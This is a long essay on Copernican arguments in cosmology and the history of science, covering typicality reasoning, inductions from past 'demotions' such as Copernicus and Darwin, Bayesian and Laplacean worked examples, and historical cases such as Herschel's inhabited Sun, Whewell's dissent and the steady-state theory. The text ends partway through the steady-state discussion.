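# Copernican arguments: what human ordinariness and past scientific revolutions tell us to expect

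## Three kinds of argument called Copernican

A Copernican argument draws a conclusion from the premise that human beings hold no privileged position. The name comes from the astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus, who in 1543 published a model of the planets in which the Earth moves round the Sun. Copernicus never stated a general principle. As *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (2024) points out, the cosmologist Hermann Bondi did in 1952, writing that the Earth "is not in a central, specially favored position". Cosmologists rely on the idea when they infer from a single vantage point what the universe is like elsewhere. Other writers have since applied it to the frequency of life on other planets, the future lifespan of humanity, the minds of aliens and the prospects of present-day science.

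These applications use at least three different inferences, all called Copernican, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

### The three inferences

Edwin Hubble found galaxies receding from us in about equal numbers in every direction. Astronomers concluded that observers in every galaxy would see the same thing, rather than that our own galaxy was at the centre of an explosion. Their reason, according to the astrophysicist Gott (1997) in *A grim reckoning*, was that only a few of the places where observers could be are special, so any given observer is more likely to be somewhere ordinary. We call this the argument from typicality.

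1. Nothing we know indicates that our position is a special one.
2. Of the positions we might have occupied, few are special and many are ordinary.
3. Where we have no evidence about which position is ours, we should give each the same credence, meaning the same degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Therefore our position is probably ordinary.

UC Riverside's press release *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says* (2026) makes a different inference. It lists the discoveries that the Earth is not the centre of the solar system, that the solar system is not the centre of the galaxy, and that the Milky Way is not the centre of the universe, and it presents a new claim about consciousness as an extension of that lesson. Historians and popular writers often call such discoveries demotions, because they are said to have removed humans or the Earth from a central or privileged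 place. The argument from past demotions runs as follows.

1. Several times people have claimed a privileged place for humanity, and each time a discovery has taken it away.
2. The claim that only creatures on Earth are conscious belongs to the same family.
3. What happened to the earlier claims in a family will probably happen to the next one.
4. Therefore the claim that only creatures on Earth are conscious will probably fall.

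The last inference, the argument from past theories, applies to scientific theories of every sort, including those that give humans no special place. For centuries, Newton's theory of gravity explained the motions of the planets very well. But *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk, 2023) recounts how tiny discrepancies remained that no permitted adjustment could remove. Physicists had to revise the theory's core principles, and Einstein's general relativity replaced it. General relativity may fail in the same way, and the argument extends this worry to other current theories.

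1. Scientists have repeatedly replaced successful theories with new ones that contradict them.
2. Present theories resemble those past theories in the respects that matter.
3. What happened to most theories of a kind will probably happen to the rest.
4. Therefore scientists will probably replace present theories with new ones that contradict them.

Philosophers know a close relative of this, which concludes that present theories are probably false, as the pessimistic induction.

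The argument from typicality does not depend on history, because its second premise rests on counting positions. *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal* (2021), a paper about a candidate signal from a neighbouring star system, even makes that premise true "by definition". The weak points are the choice of which positions to count and the third premise, which treats our position as if it had been drawn at random. One precise version of the third premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. Lacki (2021) explains it in *The Noonday Argument* as the rule that we should regard ourselves as typical of observers similar enough to us.

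The arguments from past demotions and past theories are inductions that depend entirely on the historical record. They need enough cases, a fair count of them, and some reason to think the next case will resemble the earlier ones. A historian could seriously weaken them by showing that a famous demotion never took place, or that the usual list omits claims to human distinctiveness that survived. Neither finding would affect the argument from typicality.

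Writers often mix the argument from history with the argument from typicality. In Edge's *The Copernican Principle*, a short essay for general readers, each successive astronomical discovery marks a step in the principle's "increasing validity", so humanity's past demotions become evidence for the rule. That is a legitimate way to support a rule, but any errors in the history weaken the support. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) are more careful in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* than the Riverside press release about it. They argue that if many species in the universe behave in sophisticated ways and only we are conscious, we are inexplicably lucky. Their argument doesn't use any past demotion as a premise, so a reader who rejects the whole story of humanity's demotions has, so far, no reason to reject the paper.

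The two inductions are also in tension. Someone who argues from past demotions treats the discoveries behind them as lasting corrections, while someone who argues from past theories expects scientists to replace the theories in which those discoveries were made. Copernicus's own model could support either induction, since it moved the Earth out of the centre and put the Sun there, and later astronomers moved the Sun out too. Anyone who accepts both inductions has to suppose that a demotion can outlast the theory that brought it about, as the Earth's demotion outlasted Copernicus's model.

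Much of the vocabulary for the replacement of theories comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn held that scientists usually work within a paradigm, which consists of a basic theory, standards for good work, and model problems that students learn to imitate. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and eventually the community adopts a rival. A paradigm shift replaces the standards and model problems along with the theory, so scientists on either side of one may disagree about which questions are worth asking as well as about the answers. Koberinski and colleagues accept Kuhn's point that theory shapes observation, but they think he moved too far from the view that evidence ultimately settles scientific questions. Kuhn's account describes how sciences have changed,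 and the argument from past theories needs its second and third premises to turn such a description into a forecast.

### Privileged and typical

Typicality reasoning has two versions, and *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a paper on why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, notes that they often share one name. The Copernican principle is that we do not occupy a privileged position, which in cosmology means that our location in space is not special. The principle of mediocrity is the positive rule that we should take our situation to be typical of its kind unless we have evidence otherwise. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023), a critique of how astrobiologists use the rule, describes it as treating our situation as a random sample from some suitable set. The same paper calls the Copernican principle more restricted and better defined, because it amounts to the claim that the universe looks on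 average the same from any position and in any direction.

A position can lack privilege and still be untypical. Koberinski and colleagues observe that a point chosen at random in the universe would most likely fall in a nearly empty void, so by volume any place inside a galaxy is unusual. By mass, the typical places are the centres of massive galaxies. The Earth lies towards the outer part of the Milky Way, so its position is untypical by both measures, though nobody would call it privileged.

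*Superhabitable Worlds* (2014) separates two readings of mediocrity. The first is the truism that an item taken at random from several categories is more likely to come from the largest category than from any other. The second, which is not a truism, is that we can infer which category is the largest from an item we already have. People who take the Earth as their guide to what inhabited planets are like need the second reading.

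Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence, shows what the inference requires. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls and is one of two kinds. In a mostly white urn 90 of the balls are white; in a mostly black urn only 10 are. You have no reason to favour either, so before you draw, your credence in each is 0.5. That is the prior. You then draw one ball at random, and it is white. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, here 0.9 for the mostly white urn and 0.1 for the mostly black one. Your credence after the draw, the posterior, comes from the formula

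posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ overall probability of the evidence.

Prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the mostly white urn and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the mostly black urn. The overall probability of drawing white is the sum, 0.50, so the posterior for the mostly white urn is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9.

A single ball moved the credence a long way, from 0.5 to 0.9, but the result depends on the prior. If you had started with a credence of only 0.1 in the mostly white urn, the two products would both have been 0.09 and the posterior 0.5. The result also depends on how you got the ball. If a friend had searched the urn for a white ball and handed it to you, the likelihood would be 1 on both hypotheses, and your credence would stay at 0.5. The Earth may be more like the friend's ball than the random one, because nobody could have looked out from a planet where observers never arose.

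### Assumptions and findings

The word "principle" covers both things people assume before looking and things they have found out by looking. Astronomers can find out by looking whether the Sun is a typical star of its class because, as *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) remarks, there are well-defined criteria and a great many other stars to compare. The astronomer Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, similarly treats the Copernican principle as something centuries of observation have demonstrated about our location, and reserves mediocrity for cases where information is absent.

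A default, by contrast, is an assumption we adopt when we lack evidence and drop when evidence arrives. Schwitzgebel and Pober treat all Copernican principles as defaults, and allow that strong evidence could one day show that we are at the centre of the universe. Gott gives an everyday example using his method for estimating how long something will last from its present age, which assumes that the observer has arrived at a random moment in its history. Wedding guests cannot use the method to predict how long the marriage will last, because they came to see it begin.

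In cosmology the principle falls between the two. Koberinski and colleagues call it a regulative principle, an assumption that a line of inquiry needs in order to start. Without some version of it, astronomers could not use observations made from the Earth to learn about the universe at large. They stress that this need is no evidence that the principle is true; if we lived near the middle of an enormous void, cosmology as we know it would not be feasible. In their view, the discoveries people make by using the assumption justify it. The philosopher of physics Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, reaches a similar view, and adds that denying that we have a privileged place supports few conclusions by itself. Cosmologists get their results from more specific rules, for instance that the laws of physics we discover here also hold elsewhere.

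If the principle is justified by its success, that justification does not automatically extend to subjects where it has had none. *The Science of Galaxy Formation* (2008) argues that no fundamental theory supports the principle and that nothing objective justifies its use outside the few fields where it has proved useful. Even within cosmology, one extension of it failed. Bondi and his colleague Thomas Gold built a theory on the assumption that the universe looks the same at all times as well as from all places, but the universe turned out to evolve, which ruled out both the assumption and the theory.

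### What counts as special

Every position is unique if described in enough detail. The Earth may well be the only planet in the observable universe with its mass, average distance from its star and ratio of magnesium to iron, each specified to a hundred digits. If that is enough to make the Earth special, every other planet is special too, and the Copernican principle no longer rules anything out.

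Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that being special takes more than being rare, and they illustrate this with playing cards. Suppose you are dealt the jack of clubs, four of diamonds, seven of clubs, queen of spades and seven of spades, in that order. The chance of exactly this sequence is 1 in 311,875,200, the same as the chance of the ace, king, queen, jack and ten of spades in that order. Yet only the second hand, a royal flush, would make the other players suspicious of the dealer. Schwitzgebel and Pober offer three ways of saying what else being special requires.

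The first is relevance to goals or rewards. In poker, for example, no hand beats a royal flush. The second is intuitive strikingness. A neighbour's new number plate reading OOO 000 needs an explanation in a way that XNE 488 does not, although neither plate wins a prize. The third is short describability. "The top five spades in descending order" specifies the royal flush, but we have to list the other hand card by card. Likewise, "the centre" specifies one point of the universe, while most other points need three coordinates.

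Bayes's theorem explains why such hands arouse suspicion. A cheat has a motive to deal a royal flush and hardly any motive to deal the mixed hand, so the flush is far more probable if the dealer is cheating than if the deal is fair. The mixed hand is about equally improbable either way, so it barely changes how likely we should think cheating is. Similarly, a special position is evidence against chance when another explanation would make it more probable than chance does.

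A property can meet one of the three criteria without meeting the others. A winning lottery number, for example, matters a great deal to the ticket holder but is usually neither striking nor quick to describe. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede in a note that whether something has a short description also depends on the language. In a code that reserved a single symbol for the mixed hand, that hand would be the easiest to describe. They claim only that the principle is not empty if at least one criterion works. That seems right, though it leaves open whether a particular property in a particular argument meets such a criterion.

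Lacki's *The Noonday Argument* uses a parable to show how much the conclusion depends on which position in history is treated as special. A student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher replies that 109 billion have been born so far and that, since Copernicus taught us we are not at the centre, we cannot be living at the midpoint of history. So with 95 per cent confidence, the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or trillions. A better-known argument treats the beginning and end of history as special instead, and so counts heavily against trillions of future births. The two calculations differ only in that choice, and if our place in history really were a random draw, both would be valid, as would one that treated the point a third of the way through as special.

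So the standard has to be fixed in advance, for reasons independent of the conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Pober add that the comparison group cannot be one in which we already have good evidence that we differ from the rest. Without such limits, they note, one could pick the property of having ten fingers, compare ourselves with everything that weighs between 5 grams and 500 kilograms, including boulders, and be surprised that so few of those things have ten fingers.

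## Whether Copernicus and Darwin demoted humanity

The best-known list of demotions comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, Freud (1920) argued that people disliked his theory for emotional reasons. Science had already wounded humanity's self-love twice, he said, and psychoanalysis was doing it again.

Freud called the first blow cosmological. People had taken the Earth's central position as a sign of its dominance, which suited their wish to be lords of the world, until Copernicus's model was generally accepted. Freud dated the blow from that acceptance because he knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC. The second blow was biological. Humans had denied that animals could reason and had claimed divine descent for themselves, but Charles Darwin showed that humans descended from animals.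 The third blow, which Freud thought the most painful, was the finding that much of the mind is unconscious, so that the ego "is not master in its own house".

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan called such discoveries "Great Demotions" and described people falling back from one claim of special status to another. When they learned that the Earth wasn't at the centre, they hoped it was at least the only world, but Galileo's telescope showed mountains on the Moon. They hoped the Sun was at the centre, but it lies about 30,000 light years from the middle of the Milky Way. The Milky Way is one of billions of galaxies, and the expansion of the universe has no centre. Sagan extended the series to time, since 99.998 per cent of cosmic history had passed before humans appeared, and to motion, since Einstein's special relativity gives no observer a privileged state of motion. Darwin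 comes near the end of his list.

*How Far Should We Take Our Cosmic Humility?*, a 2023 Scientific American article by the astrophysicist Mario Livio, credits the galactic steps to Harlow Shapley, who showed early in the twentieth century that the solar system lies in the outskirts of the Milky Way, and Edwin Hubble, who showed a few years later that other galaxies exist. Livio adds a possible further step, the multiverse, a vast collection of universes that would include ours. The multiverse is still conjecture, and Livio notes that it could instead make our universe unusual, because most universes would probably be lifeless if the constants of physics varied at random from one to another.

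Shapley showed that the Sun is not at the centre of the Galaxy, and Hubble showed that the Milky Way is not the only galaxy. The beliefs they overturned were fairly new. Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, points out that people placed the solar system at the centre of the Galaxy only when they could no longer place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The story that science humbled an age-old human pride therefore depends mainly on Copernicus and Darwin.

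### The lowest place in the universe

Geocentrism is the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Anthropocentrism is the belief that humans are the most important things in it, or that it exists for them. In *The great Copernican cliché* (2001), the intellectual historian Dennis Danielson argues that the standard story, in which Copernicus demoted humanity, confuses the two.

His case starts from Aristotle's physics. Aristotle thought heavy things moved towards the centre of the universe because the place itself attracted them, whereas in Newton's physics the Earth's mass does the attracting. Earth, the heaviest of the four elements, collected at the centre. Our planet was therefore in the middle because of its weight, and its position was not an honour.

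Medieval writers went further and treated the central position as a mark of low rank. The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides compared the universe to an animal's body, but noted that the heart sits in the middle, protected by the organs it governs, while the noblest part of the universe is the outermost sphere. He wrote that bodies become darker, more solid and more inert closer to the centre. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan frozen in ice at the centre. As late as 1568, the French essayist Montaigne wrote that we live "in the lowest story of the house".

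If the centre was the bottom, moving the Earth away from it raised its status, and leading Copernicans described the change that way. Galileo argued in 1610 that the Earth lights the Moon just as the Moon lights the Earth, and that it is "not the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect". Johannes Kepler thought that a creature made for contemplation needed a moving observatory. He believed the Earth's orbit was ideal because Mercury and Venus were inside it and Mars, Jupiter and Saturn were outside. He pitied the inhabitants of Jupiter and suggested that God had given them four moons as a consolation. Copernicus wrote that God had framed the universe for our sake.

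As advocates, Galileo and Kepler had every reason to make their theory sound attractive, so Danielson's best evidence concerns their opponents. In 1640 John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus, set out the objections he thought he had to answer. One was that the Earth must be at the centre because it consists of baser matter than anything else in the world, and the centre is the worst place, farthest from the incorruptible heavens. Wilkins replied that nobody had proved the Earth to be baser than the planets or the centre to be the worst place. Nobody who considered the centre a place of honour would have raised this objection, so some geocentrists must still have considered it the worst place almost a century after Copernicus's book.

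Copernicans themselves made the accusation of pride soon afterwards. In the 1650s the French writer Cyrano de Bergerac mocked people for thinking nature was made only for them. In 1686 Bernard de Fontenelle published a popular dialogue whose narrator is grateful to Copernicus for humbling people who had taken the best place in the universe. In 1810 Goethe wrote of the "colossal privilege" that the Earth had to give up.

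Danielson admits that he can't fully explain the change. Copernicus had described the Sun as seated on a royal throne at the centre, and Danielson suspects that later readers assumed the centre had always been a place of honour. He also suspects that modern writers like a story in which they have outgrown their ancestors' vanity.

The French historian Rémi Brague, whose work Danielson uses, found only one major medieval thinker who treated the centre as an honour. Saadia Gaon, a tenth-century Jewish theologian, argued that nature puts the noblest part of a thing in the middle, like the yolk in an egg or the heart in the chest. He reasoned that because the Earth is in the middle of the heavens, the purpose of creation must be on the Earth. That purpose had to be humans, since soil and water are lifeless and animals lack reason. Brague thought this "utterly out of tune" with the rest of medieval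 thought. Classical examples are scarce too. *Quote of the Day* (2012), a blog post, reproduces a passage that identifies just one among the ancient texts that the philosopher Hans Blumenberg quotes in his history of Copernicanism. In it, Seneca wrote that Nature had put us at the centre to give us a view of the whole.

### A universe made for humans

Humans could occupy a low place in a universe that was made for them. Stoffel (2001), in *Géocentrisme, héliocentrisme, anthropocentrisme*, agrees with Danielson about the centre, but he distinguishes the belief that humans hold the place of honour from the belief that everything exists for their benefit. Medieval Christians rarely held the first belief but quite often held the second. For instance, the thirteenth-century bishop Robert Grosseteste wrote that the heavens move only so that humans can be born, until the Church is complete. Stoffel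 compares medieval humanity to an audience sitting in the dark on the stage while the performers play around it under the lights.

Çimen (2023), in *Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism*, argues against Danielson using Danielson's own sources. Danielson quotes the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola on the "filthy parts of the lower world". Çimen shows that in the same work Pico has God tell man that he stands at the centre so that he can see everything more easily. Thomas Aquinas called the Earth the most ignoble of bodies, but he thought it reasonable to say that the heavenly bodies were made for us, arguing that the rational soul surpasses them by far more than they surpass the human body. Çimen concludes that Cyrano and Fontenelle were right, and that Copernicanism did deal a major blow to human vanity.

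The texts support only part of that conclusion. Danielson had written that for most authorities before Copernicus, geocentrism did not "entail or even accompany" claims that humans were supremely important. Grosseteste, Pico and Aquinas show that the two beliefs sometimes went together, so "or even accompany" is too strong. They are much weaker evidence that one belief entailed the other. Aquinas bases human importance on the soul, whose rank doesn't change if the Earth moves. Pico does connect our importance with our location, but the advantage he mentions is a good view, and Kepler claimed the same advantage for a moving Earth.

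The new astronomy was a greater threat to the belief that everything exists for humans, and some of its opponents said so. In 1615 Galileo's friend Benedetto Castelli reported a conversation with the archbishop of Pisa, whose main argument was that all things were created for man and that the Earth therefore cannot move as the stars do. The size of the universe raised a similar problem. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift against the more distant ones during the year. Nobody could detect such a shift, so Copernicans had to suppose that the stars were enormously far away. In Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*, Simplicio, who defends the old astronomy, asks who could benefit from all that empty space. His opponent Salviati replies that the Sun ripens a single grape as thoroughly as if it had nothing else to do, and that the grape would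 be foolish to think that sunlight was reserved for it. Salviati gives up the idea that everything is for us but still believes that God looks after us completely. Kepler kept both ideas and went on calling man the final purpose of creation.

Stoffel's later article argues that the standard story and its critics both oversimplify. Some people in the seventeenth century still pictured the universe vertically, with heaven at the top. They thought the Earth had risen, and wondered why the Sun had sunk to the bottom. Others pictured a sphere with power radiating from the middle, and thought the Earth had lost the best position. McGuire, writing in the *London Review of Books*, similarly notes that one can say Copernicus brought the planets down to the Earth's level or that he turned the Earth into a wandering star. So there was no single answer at the time to whether he had demoted the Earth.

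Stoffel also thinks historians have concentrated on the wrong property of the Earth. Many geocentrists, he says, thought the Earth was privileged because it could stay still while the heavens did the work of moving round it. He quotes little evidence for this in the article, but a passage from Fontenelle in Stoffel's earlier paper fits it well. In that passage, Copernicus loads the Earth with as many motions as he can, to punish it for the long rest it had awarded itself.

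### What Darwin refuted

The historian Gabriel Finkelstein, quoted by the journalist John Horgan in Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, says Freud took his comparison of Copernicus and Darwin from a eulogy for Darwin. The German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave the eulogy in Berlin after Darwin's death in 1882. Du Bois-Reymond said that until Darwin, man had stood quite apart from the animals, "as a being absolutely incommensurable with them".

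Darwin refuted the claim that humans had a separate origin by showing that they share ancestors with other animals. Sagan quotes a note Darwin wrote on the origin of man: "More humble and I think truer to consider him created from animals." Darwin also refuted the claim that only a designer could have fitted living things so well to their lives, by showing that natural selection can do so.

Freud drew a stronger conclusion, that man is "not different from, or better than, the animals". Common descent doesn't establish this, since whales descend from land animals and are very different from them. To find out which abilities only humans have, we need to study other animals, and Sagan does cite evidence of this kind. He says chimpanzees reason, are self-conscious, make tools and show devotion. But his list of supposedly unique human traits also includes language and religion, which he doesn't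 mention when he discusses chimpanzees. He also grants that every species has distinctive traits, though he thinks people have exaggerated ours.

Du Bois-Reymond drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Freud's about humanity's rank. He said in the eulogy that Darwin's theory allows man to take "his proper place at the head of his brethren", whereas before he had no place among them. The theory supports this no more than it supports Freud's version, because it describes a branching tree of species in which none ranks above the others.

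Darwin did more than Copernicus to weaken the case that humans exist for a purpose. One reason to think that someone intended humans to exist was that no natural process seemed able to produce them, and Darwin found one that could. Believers can still hold that God meant evolution to lead to us, but they can no longer argue for this on the grounds that nothing else explains our existence.

### Location, purpose and value

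"Demotion" can mean losing a central location, a cosmic purpose or value, and none of these losses entails another. Maimonides put the Earth at the centre but warned his readers not to think that the spheres and the angels existed for our sake, while Kepler, who placed the Earth away from the centre, still believed that the universe existed for us. An unplanned child is worth no less than a planned one, so humans could matter a great deal even if nobody intended them.

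Danielson, in *The Bones of Copernicus* (2009), asked astronomers and cosmologists what they thought of our place in the universe. The cosmologist Jim Peebles answered that we are "exceedingly minor insignificant debris". Wendy Freedman, then director of the Carnegie Observatories, distinguished being in a significant place from accomplishing something significant, and she thought it highly significant that a species had become curious enough to ask such questions. Jaymie Matthews, who searches for planets around other stars, discussed the finding that atoms make up no more than about 5 per cent of the universe's mass. He said that we used to think we were the flour in the cosmic recipe, and now we may be the spices. None of them disputed the astronomy, but they disagreed about what makes something significant, which observations cannot settle.

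The same article quotes the physicists Stephen Hawking and George Ellis, who wrote in 1973 that "we have been steadily demoted" since Copernicus. They list demotions to a medium-sized planet, a medium-sized star and the outer edge of a fairly average galaxy. These are all facts about size and location, so predicting a future loss of purpose or value from them requires a further argument.

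## Inferring the next demotion from the earlier ones

People who expect further demotions usually point to how many there have already been. Sagan admitted that nobody had found intelligent life elsewhere and that the question was wide open. But if he had to guess, he wrote, "especially considering our long sequence of failed chauvinisms", he would guess that the universe is full of beings far more intelligent than we are. The sequence was one of several reasons for his guess, along with others such as the number of planets and the time available for evolution, and he didn't call the result a demonstration.

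Stated exactly, the induction runs as follows.

1. In n earlier cases, people claimed that humans or their surroundings were special in some respect, and evidence later settled whether they were right.
2. In s of those cases they were wrong.
3. A new claim, which evidence has not yet settled, resembles the earlier ones.
4. Therefore the new claim is probably wrong, and more probably the closer s is to n and the larger n is.

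### Who picks the cases

Freud counted three blows, one of which was his own theory. Sagan counted about ten. Mario Livio included Darwin in his list for Scientific American but not in a very similar one for Edge, and he ended both lists with the conjectural multiverse.

A more serious problem is that all these writers set out to list demotions. They would have left out any claim to special status that survived, so s equals n in every list, whatever the true rate of failure. The same problem arose with the friend who searched the urn for a white ball.

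The cases are not independent either. In Sagan's telling, people fall back from each failed claim to the next, which amounts to making the same claim again. The discoveries of mountains on the Moon and of the Earth's motion also belong together, since both helped establish that the Earth is one planet among several. Ten cases may therefore contain only three or four separate tests.

The forecast also depends on which earlier claim we think the new one resembles. The claim that no other planet in our galaxy has intelligent inhabitants resembles both the claim that the Earth is the only world, which was false, and the claim that the Moon has no intelligent inhabitants, which was true. Someone who compares it to the first will expect it to be false, while someone who compares it to the second will expect it to be true.

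### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to put a number on inductions of this kind. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, that the trials don't influence one another, and that before the first trial you consider all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. If you then see s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

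(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Five claims to special status that evidence has settled, all ending in demotion, might be those overturned by the Earth's loss of the centre, the common descent of humans and animals, the Sun's place far from the middle of the Galaxy, the existence of other galaxies, and the planets of other stars. If each claim has the same chance p of ending in demotion, the chance of five in a row is p⁵. If all values of p were equally likely at the start, the five demotions give each value a weight proportional to p⁵. The weighted average of p is the integral of p⁶ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p⁵ over the same range, or 1/7 ÷ 1/6, which is 6/7. The next claim to special status would then have about an 86 per cent chance of failing.

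In three other cases, people expected the Earth or our era to be ordinary and were wrong. The Moon and the Sun have no inhabitants, and the universe has not always looked as it does today. Including these cases makes five demotions in eight trials, for which the rule gives 6/10. Sagan's ten out of ten would give 11/12, and counting the original five alone as two independent discoveries would give 3/4.

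The assumptions are doubtful here even if everyone agrees on the count. There is no reason to think that a claim about the position of the Sun and a claim about consciousness have the same chance of being false, as two tosses of one bent coin have the same chance of landing heads. With so few trials, the result also depends heavily on the starting assumption, which gives any claim that humans are special a 1/2 chance of being false before there is any evidence.

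Laplace knew that counting past events is a poor substitute for understanding what causes them. He applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would be far more confident.

### Ordinariness as a source of predictions

Past predictions are a better sample than past demotions, because people made them without knowing how they would turn out. Several thinkers reasoned that the Earth or the Sun was ordinary and used this to predict things nobody could yet check, and some of them were right.

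According to *The Surprising History of Claims for Life on the Sun* (Crowe, 2011), the Italian philosopher Giordano Bruno was the first author to claim, in the late sixteenth century, that the stars are suns with inhabited planets around them. Two centuries later the astronomer William Herschel, in *On the Nature and Construction of the Sun and Fixed Stars* (1795), argued that stars must shine as the Sun does, because they are too far away for us to see otherwise. He also thought that stars such as Algol vary in brightness because they rotate and have spots, like the Sun. His conclusion was right even though he was wrong about Algol, which dims because a companion star passes in front of it. After 1858 astronomers could learn what stars are made of and how hot they are by splitting starlight into its colours.

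The prediction that other stars have planets met more resistance. For a while, Sagan recalls, most astronomers believed that the solar system had formed when another star nearly collided with the Sun. Such near misses are very rare, so there should have been hardly any other planetary systems. When Sagan published his book in 1994, observers had firm evidence of just three planets outside the solar system, all orbiting the remnant of a dead star. They have since found so many that, according to *Fermi's Paradox*, the discoveries decisively disprove the old theories that planetary systems form only through rare events.

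Galaxies beyond our own were also predicted by analogy. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1755 that there were other systems of stars like the Milky Way, and in 1785 Herschel wrote that some of the nebulae, faint patches of light in the sky, were probably much larger than the Milky Way. Hubble confirmed in the 1920s that other galaxies exist.

### Inhabitants of the Moon and the Sun

Herschel used the same kind of analogy to conclude that people live on the Sun. He had discovered Uranus and was probably the best observer alive, and he based his case on years of watching sunspots. The spots appeared to lie below the bright surface, so he inferred that the surface was a layer of luminous cloud and that the spots were gaps through which he could see a dark, solid globe with mountains and valleys. He therefore called the Sun "a very eminent, large, and lucid planet" and thought it was probably inhabited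 like the other planets.

He answered the objection about heat by arguing that sunlight produces heat only when it falls on suitable material. This, he said, is why high mountains are covered in ice although nothing shelters them from the Sun's rays. The ground beneath the solar clouds might likewise be made of something that sunlight barely warms.

Herschel then made an argument as Copernican as anything in Sagan. He imagined someone on the Moon who thinks the Earth exists only to carry the Moon around and light its nights. We would put this down to ignorance, he argued, because we know how much life there is on the Earth, but we make the same mistake if we regard the Sun as merely a centre of attraction for our own planet.

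The story takes an inhabited Moon for granted, and Herschel also argued that the Moon was inhabited. He thought inhabitants were probable because the Moon resembles the Earth in having mountains, seasons, days and nights. Critics objected that it has no large seas, no dense clouds and hardly any air. He replied that these differences strengthened his case, since birds, fish and humans live in very different conditions on Earth and nature never repeats itself exactly. If both similarities and differences count in favour of inhabitants, no observation of the Moon's surface can count against them.

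Crowe found about fifty authors before 1900 who, like Herschel, supported life on the Sun. One was the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who thought that gravity there would allow only tiny creatures. In 1787 a London doctor named John Elliot stood trial for firing pistols near a woman and setting her cloak alight. His defence was insanity, and a witness cited a paper in which Elliot had claimed that the Sun is inhabited. Herschel published the same opinion eight years later in Britain's leading scientific journal. The French astronomer François Arago later remarked that the ideas of a madman had become almost universally accepted.

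In 1837 the Scottish writer Thomas Dick even estimated the populations of other worlds. He multiplied England's population density, 280 people per square mile, by the surface area of each planet, moon and asteroid, ignoring any oceans. By his estimate, Saturn's rings and every planet and asteroid except Vesta had more people than the Earth.

These writers were arguably relying on theology as much as on human ordinariness. Many believed that God makes nothing in vain, so an empty globe would be a waste. Herschel worried that stars packed too closely to have planets would be "mere useless brilliant points" unless someone lived on them. Theology is a fair excuse for some of the failures, but not for that of the philosopher Auguste Comte, who said that true science is opposed to all theology. Comte repeatedly endorsed extraterrestrials, and he wrote that the inhabitants of the Sun had as much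 reason as we have to claim the solar system for themselves.

People stopped believing in life on the Sun without anyone leading a campaign against the idea. Crowe thinks it became impossible to believe as physicists and astronomers learned more about stars. By 1870 the astronomer Richard Proctor, who still favoured the idea of life on other planets, considered life on the Sun too bizarre to discuss.

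Belief in Martians lasted longer. In 1906 the American astronomer Percival Lowell argued that an advanced civilisation had built a network of canals on Mars. His main evidence was a pattern of straight lines he saw through his telescope, but the lines were an illusion. Because he relied mainly on observation, his mistake counts less against reasoning from ordinariness than Herschel's does.

### Whewell's dissent

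In 1853 William Whewell, the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, anonymously published an essay arguing against the idea that other worlds are inhabited. He had earlier supported the idea, for example in an 1827 sermon, according to daviddarling.info's *Whewell, William (1794–1866)*.

Whewell's best argument came from geology. *The Plurality of Worlds* points out that the ancient strata hold the remains of countless animals but no human skeletons. They also contain nothing like a coin, which even on its own would be evidence of property, government, mining, writing and the wish to be remembered. Human history was therefore extremely short compared with the time during which the Earth had supported only "mere brute creatures". Whewell reasoned that if the Earth could go without intelligent inhabitants for nearly all of its existence, other planets could be without them now. Anyone who thought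 an empty planet would be a waste had to explain why the Earth itself had gone so long without intelligent life.

This argument also treats the Earth as typical, but it uses the planet's whole history, whereas Herschel and Dick used only its present state. By modern estimates, the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and our species about 300,000, so humans have been here for roughly one part in 15,000 of its history. If you visited a planet with the same history at a random point in those 4.5 billion years, you would almost certainly find no people there.

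In *Geology Versus Astronomy*, the Scottish geologist Hugh Miller replied that Whewell had concluded too much, because geology showed only that the other planets might get their inhabitants later, perhaps in the very distant future. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Whewell proved that the planets will always be empty, but in making it Miller gives up the claim that they are inhabited today.

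Whewell was right that the Sun's other planets have no intelligent inhabitants. But he was wrong to think that geologists had firmly established the separate creation of species, and that there was "no transition from man to animals". Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* six years later.

### A universe that looks the same at all times

The boldest modern prediction based on ordinariness was the steady-state theory, which failed. It held that the universe looks the same at all times. Bondi and Gold proposed it in 1948, and Fred Hoyle developed it independently the same year.

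But the universe is expanding, which should thin it out. To keep the density constant, new matter has to appear everywhere. If H is the fraction by which distances grow each year, volumes grow by about 3H, so matter must appear at a rate of 3H times the existing density. That is roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, far too little to notice in a laboratory.

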